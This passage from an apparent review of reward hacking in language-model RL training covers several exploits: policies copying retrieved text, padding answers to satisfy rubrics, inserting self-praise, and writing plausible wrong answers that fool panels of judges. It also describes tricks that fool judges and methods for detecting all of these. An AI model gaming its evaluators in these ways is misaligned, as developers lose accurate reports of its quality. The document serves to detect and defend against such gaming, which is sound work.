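Using only a program avoids that risk, but the program may reject correct answers. Huang and colleagues found that programs almost never accept a wrong answer but reject 14% of correct ones on average, because the same answer can take many forms. The rejection rate was higher for answers from stronger models. If training changes how a policy writes its answers, the gap between the judge's results and the program's may therefore grow even when nothing is wrong with the judge. Reading a few of the answers that the judge accepts and the program rejects should show which is wrong.

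Answers based on retrieved documents need to be checked against known answers because they can look well supported and still be wrong. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a policy trained to search for information and answer questions. Its training score reached about 0.50 and its answers looked well sourced and well formatted, but the share that exactly matched the known answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. This is a single troubled run, and the paper is unclear about when the problem began. The table shows that the training score and the exact-match rate had already diverged at step 1,000, while the text gives step 1,302 as the point of divergence.

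Some developers reward faithfulness, the share of an answer's sentences that a checker finds supported by the retrieved passages. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) reports that sentences models wrote themselves were unsupported more than three times as often as sentences they copied. A policy can therefore raise its reward by copying more, whether or not the copied text answers the question.

Comparing raters' verdicts with the checker's could miss this exploit completely, because raters who also check whether each sentence has support will correctly agree with the checker about copied sentences. Comparing the answers with known facts would reveal the problem, and asking which whole answer is better might too. All the standard methods in the study raised the faithfulness reward, but two model judges comparing whole answers preferred none of the resulting policies to the starting model. This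 comparison is limited because the judges were models, not people.

### Judges from other families

Most open-ended tasks have no known answers, so developers have other models grade the outputs. *MEMENTO* (2026), a paper on a system for working through long documents, reports frequent hacking in early experiments, so it trained against one judge, Qwen3-14B, and measured results with another, the much larger Qwen3-235B. This is better than using the same judge twice, but models from the same family probably share some errors.

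Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of judges from three companies: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They had the panel grade the same answers as the training judge, using the same rubric, to find that judge's errors. They also had the panel compare answers from before and after training, once with the rubric and once without it, to find gaps in the rubric.

For the first comparison, they looked every 25 steps at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit, and calculated the share that all three panel judges rejected:

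| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weaker) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (stronger) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The share of new credits that are wrong can rise even if the judge isn't making more mistakes. Suppose 39 of 100 new credits are wrong at first. If the policy later stops improving and correct new credits drop from 61 to 21, the same 39 mistakes make up 65% of the total. The researchers describe training as producing more errors of the same kinds, so a drop in correct credits is probably not the whole explanation. Still, a developer using this measure should report the counts as well as the share.

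The judges' errors fell into three groups of similar size: crediting answers that met only part of a criterion, crediting claims that the answer never stated, and accepting something related to the criterion but not the same. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions. A stronger judge may therefore make fewer exploitable errors but still make all three kinds.

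In the second comparison, the panel's preference reversed depending on whether it used the rubric. For the medical policy trained against the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the starting model's answers on 78.4% without it.

The likely reason is that rubrics mostly reward what an answer contains. Mahmoud and colleagues had a model classify 12,956 criteria. Those that reward including something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that require a claim to be true, or something to be absent, carried 8.6%. Training raised the share of inclusion criteria that answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, but the share they met of the criteria for truth or absence fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

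For example, a medical rubric might give points for naming three possible causes of chest pain. A policy that lists fifteen will probably include those three, and the rubric may not deduct points for the others. Someone who is asked only which answer is better can object to the long list and to any false claims in it. The panel's rubric-free ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, rose by 1.07 points for completeness but fell by 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness.

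An outside benchmark doesn't show which verdict is right. The same policy kept improving on HealthBench, a test with rubrics written by doctors, but 76% of the weight in those rubrics also goes to criteria that reward including something. The judgments made without a rubric came from models too, and each setting had only one training run. People would have to compare the answers without seeing the rubric, and with enough time to check the facts.

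### Why several judges can be fooled together

Adding judges helps most when they make different mistakes. If three judges each accept 10% of bad answers and their mistakes are independent, all three will accept only 0.1% of bad answers. If they all accept the same bad answers, the panel will still accept 10%.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* tested this by showing its policy's wrong answers to judges from other families:

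| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the training judge) | 65% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| All three together | 44% | 55% |

The training did not use Llama or Gemma, but both accepted more wrong answers afterwards. This suggests that the policy had learned to write errors that look plausible to many models, not just its own judge. The figures come from one of three training runs, and the average for the whole panel across all three was higher, at 65%.

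The panel failed mostly because each judge accepted so many wrong answers, and only partly because the judges shared errors. The three judges unanimously accepted 581 wrong answers. If they had made their mistakes independently, at the rates in the table, they would still have unanimously accepted about 497. A developer should therefore measure each judge's false acceptance rate before trusting a panel of any size.

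When the whole panel was used as the reward, the policy learned to satisfy all three judges, and the share of its wrong answers that they all accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, a fourth judge outside the reward, rose from 56% to 85%. A panel kept for auditing should therefore not be part of the reward, although Liu and colleagues found that even a stronger judge outside the training loop can be fooled.

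### Signs of hacking in the training record

In principle, a developer can search a training run's record of prompts, outputs and scores for the point when a new behavior began to earn rewards. Such a search is hard to test because nobody knows when reward hacking began in an ordinary run.

Wang and colleagues got around this by planting the bias themselves. One judge scored each output normally, and a second added 0.5 to the score whenever the output had a certain feature. They tested four features: particular words, phrases of blessing or reassurance, praise of the answer within the answer, and a fixed structure. They trained the small model Qwen3-4B twice with each feature, once on general instructions and once on medical questions, for a total of eight runs.

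Hacking emerged in six of the eight cases. It did not appear for blessing phrases in the general instructions or for the fixed structure in the medical answers. The researchers suspect that the policy rarely produced those features there and would have needed more training to discover the bonus.

For the other six, they defined the onset as the first step at which the average bonus and the share of top-scoring outputs with the feature had both passed their respective thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the step that came up most often. Since the bonus is either 0 or 0.5, their lowest threshold of 0.08 means that about 16% of outputs had earned it, so hacking was well under way at the onset. A random sample of 20 outputs would already include at least one that earned the bonus 97% of the time, though a reader would still have to recognize it.

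Five of the authors then checked whether people could see the features. They rated the feature as absent, weak or dominant in 120 outputs from before, around and after the onset in four of the runs, without knowing the training step or score. They agreed closely, with an alpha of 0.897. All five gave the same rating to 85 of the outputs, and at least three agreed on every output. But the raters had a definition of the feature in front of them, so the audit doesn't show that they would have noticed it unprompted.

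The researchers also built a detection agent, a language model that can read the record, run calculations and test its own guesses about what has changed. It saw the prompts, outputs, rubrics and total scores, but not the bonus. Its better version came close to the reference in five of the six runs:

| Run | Reference onset (range) | Agent's estimate | Error in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, particular words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 16 |
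| Instructions, fixed structure | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 82 |
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 4 |
| Medical, blessing phrases | 68 (68–79) | 75 | 7 |
| Medical, particular words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | 5 |
| Medical, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | 6 |

The average error was 20 steps. Most of it came from the run with the fixed structure, where the habit spread so gradually that the reference is uncertain by 142 steps. Comparing checkpoints seems to have been essential. A simpler monitor that used the same model but judged 16 checkpoints one at a time missed the hacking in three of the six runs. Showing this monitor the scores did not help.

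The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) correctly reports that the agent flagged all six hacked runs, but the evaluation left out the two runs without hacking, so it did not measure how often the agent raises false alarms. The agent also worked after the fact, with the whole record available. It could help a developer choose a checkpoint from before the hacking started, but it has not been shown to give a warning in time to stop training. Real judges also have many overlapping biases, which are probably harder to find than a single planted one.

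Comparing only the first and last checkpoints can also miss hacking of the planted biases. On HealthBench, the starting model scored 42.8 and a policy trained without a planted bias scored 47.4. Two of the three hacked medical policies ended slightly above the starting model, at 43.2 and 44.4. The third, which had learned to praise itself, fell to 36.1.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a different signal that needs no second judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, had it write answers, and measured how much less likely the policy would be to write the same answers without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. The signal tracked the panel's scores closely in all four main runs, with correlations from 0.91 to 0.97, and peaked within 100 steps of them. The training judge's own scores gave no such signal, since they were highest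 at or near the end of every run. However, the signal measures only how well a policy follows the rubric, so it won't reveal what the rubric leaves out.

### Testing the judge with known tricks

A developer can also look for weaknesses before training starts. Huang and colleagues tested a range of judges on wrong answers built from 13 kinds of trick, such as stray symbols, gibberish, and a claim that the answer is correct. Their fine-tuned judge accepted 35% of the answers that opened with a false claim of authority. xVerify, a judge that gives a verdict with no reasoning, accepted about 1% or less of the answers for each main kind of trick. When they trained a policy against xVerify, xVerify's scores stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training.

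But a judge can fail this test and still not be exploited during training. The small model without fine-tuning accepted stray symbols 24% of the time, yet the policy never exploited this weakness. Exposure, the measure described earlier, can explain such cases because it also accounts for how often the policy produces the trick. Lyu and colleagues measured both rates before training, using 471 problems to test the judge and 4,000 answers sampled from the policy, about 5% of what it would write during training.

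Neither the judge's acceptance rate for a trick nor the policy's rate of producing it is enough alone to identify the first trick to take over. In the 12 main runs where exposure identified that trick, the acceptance rate did so in only 6 and the production rate in only 2. In each of six further runs, the researchers planted two tricks, chosen so that exposure pointed to one and one of the two rates alone pointed to the other. They recorded their predictions before training, and all six were right.

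They also tested the effect of blocking a trick by having a program reject one of the known patterns in each of four runs. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern would come first in three of them. Blocking the pattern that had taken over in the original run delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps before the policy found another, so fixing a single loophole may achieve very little.

The method can rank only the tricks on its list. The experiments used one small policy and 14 known patterns that the researchers had planted. Newer judges may also pass the test too easily. Qwen3.8-27B accepted each test string on at most 1.5% of problems, but it could still be vulnerable to subtler exploits, such as a well-written answer with an invented fact.

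Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, test the judge on the policy's own outputs, so they don't need a list of strings. They rewrite each output in two ways, five times each. One set of rewrites changes the format, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headings, and the other changes the wording but keeps the format. They then calculate

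G = format effect / (format effect + content effect)

where each effect is the average drop in the judge's score after the rewrite. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) A high G means that the score depends mainly on format. Su's test, which added headings and bullet points to existing answers, used a similar idea.

The researchers combined this test with two other detectors and compared the results with human labels on 1,200 pairs of answers from four tasks and two judges. They report that 74.2% of the flagged cases were real (precision) and that the method found 78.6% of all real cases (recall). The warnings typically came three checkpoints before people began to prefer other answers.

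The true overall precision and recall are probably slightly lower than reported, because the reported figures are identical to those for the best of the eight combinations of task and judge. A simple average of the eight gives a precision of 72% and a recall of 76%.

The formula can also give values of G outside its intended range of 0 to 1. In the paper's own example of format exploitation, the format effect is 0.31 and the content effect is −0.12, so G is about 1.6. Both kinds of rewrite must also preserve the meaning, so it isn't clear why rewording a good answer should lower its score. One of the other detectors tracks the judge's correlation with human scores, so the full system still depends partly on raters.

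### When to call in raters and what to show them

A developer could run the known-answer check and an outside panel at every checkpoint and call in raters when the results begin to diverge from the reward. The threshold for calling them in has to allow for noise. If the judge and the known answers disagree on 10% of 1,000 answers at each of two checkpoints, chance alone can change the gap between their scores by almost three points. Over a long run, at least one checkpoint will probably cross a threshold of that size by chance. Lyu and colleagues counted a pattern as exploited only when it had risen by at least five points at two evaluations in a row, and a similar rule would prevent many false alarms.

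A second reason to call in human raters is doubt about the automated check itself. Akter and colleagues call for human review when they can't be confident that a rewrite has kept the meaning of the original. Review was needed at 4.2% of checkpoints and took about 25 minutes per training run of ten checkpoints. Developers should also consult raters before training if a judge accepts a trick that the policy already produces, because raters can say whether similar answers are ever acceptable.

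The kind of alarm determines what the raters should see:

| What the check found | What to show raters | What they can decide |
|---|---|---|
| The judge accepts answers that a program rejects | Those answers, with the correct ones beside them | Whether the judge or the program is wrong |
| The panel rejects criteria that the judge credits | The answer and the criterion, without either verdict | Whether the answer meets the criterion |
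| The panel's preference reverses without the rubric | Both answers and their sources, without the rubric | Which answer is better, and what the rubric leaves out |
| A new habit appears in the training record | Outputs from just before and just after, for the same prompts | Whether the habit makes the answers worse |
| The score drops when the format changes | The original and the rewrite, in random order | Whether the two are equally good |

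Raters find more exploits among flagged outputs than in a random sample. Of the cases that Akter and colleagues collected, 100 random ones would contain about 17 real exploits, while 100 flagged ones would contain about 72. When exploits are rarer, flagging still helps, but more of the flagged cases are false alarms. If an exploit occurred in 1% of outputs, then with the same recall and the reported false alarm rate of 6.2%, only about 11% of flagged cases would be real. Raters who know that many flagged outputs may be false alarms are less likely to assume that everything they see is bad, and mixing in some unflagged outputs would also help.

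Part of the rating budget should still go to outputs chosen at random from the full set, including those on which every check agrees. Sampling only the outputs on which judges disagreed would have missed the 581 wrong maths answers that all three judges accepted, more than half of the wrong answers in that run. A program could find those errors by comparing the outputs with the correct answers. For essays or medical replies, a person would have to come across the errors in the random sample and recognise them.
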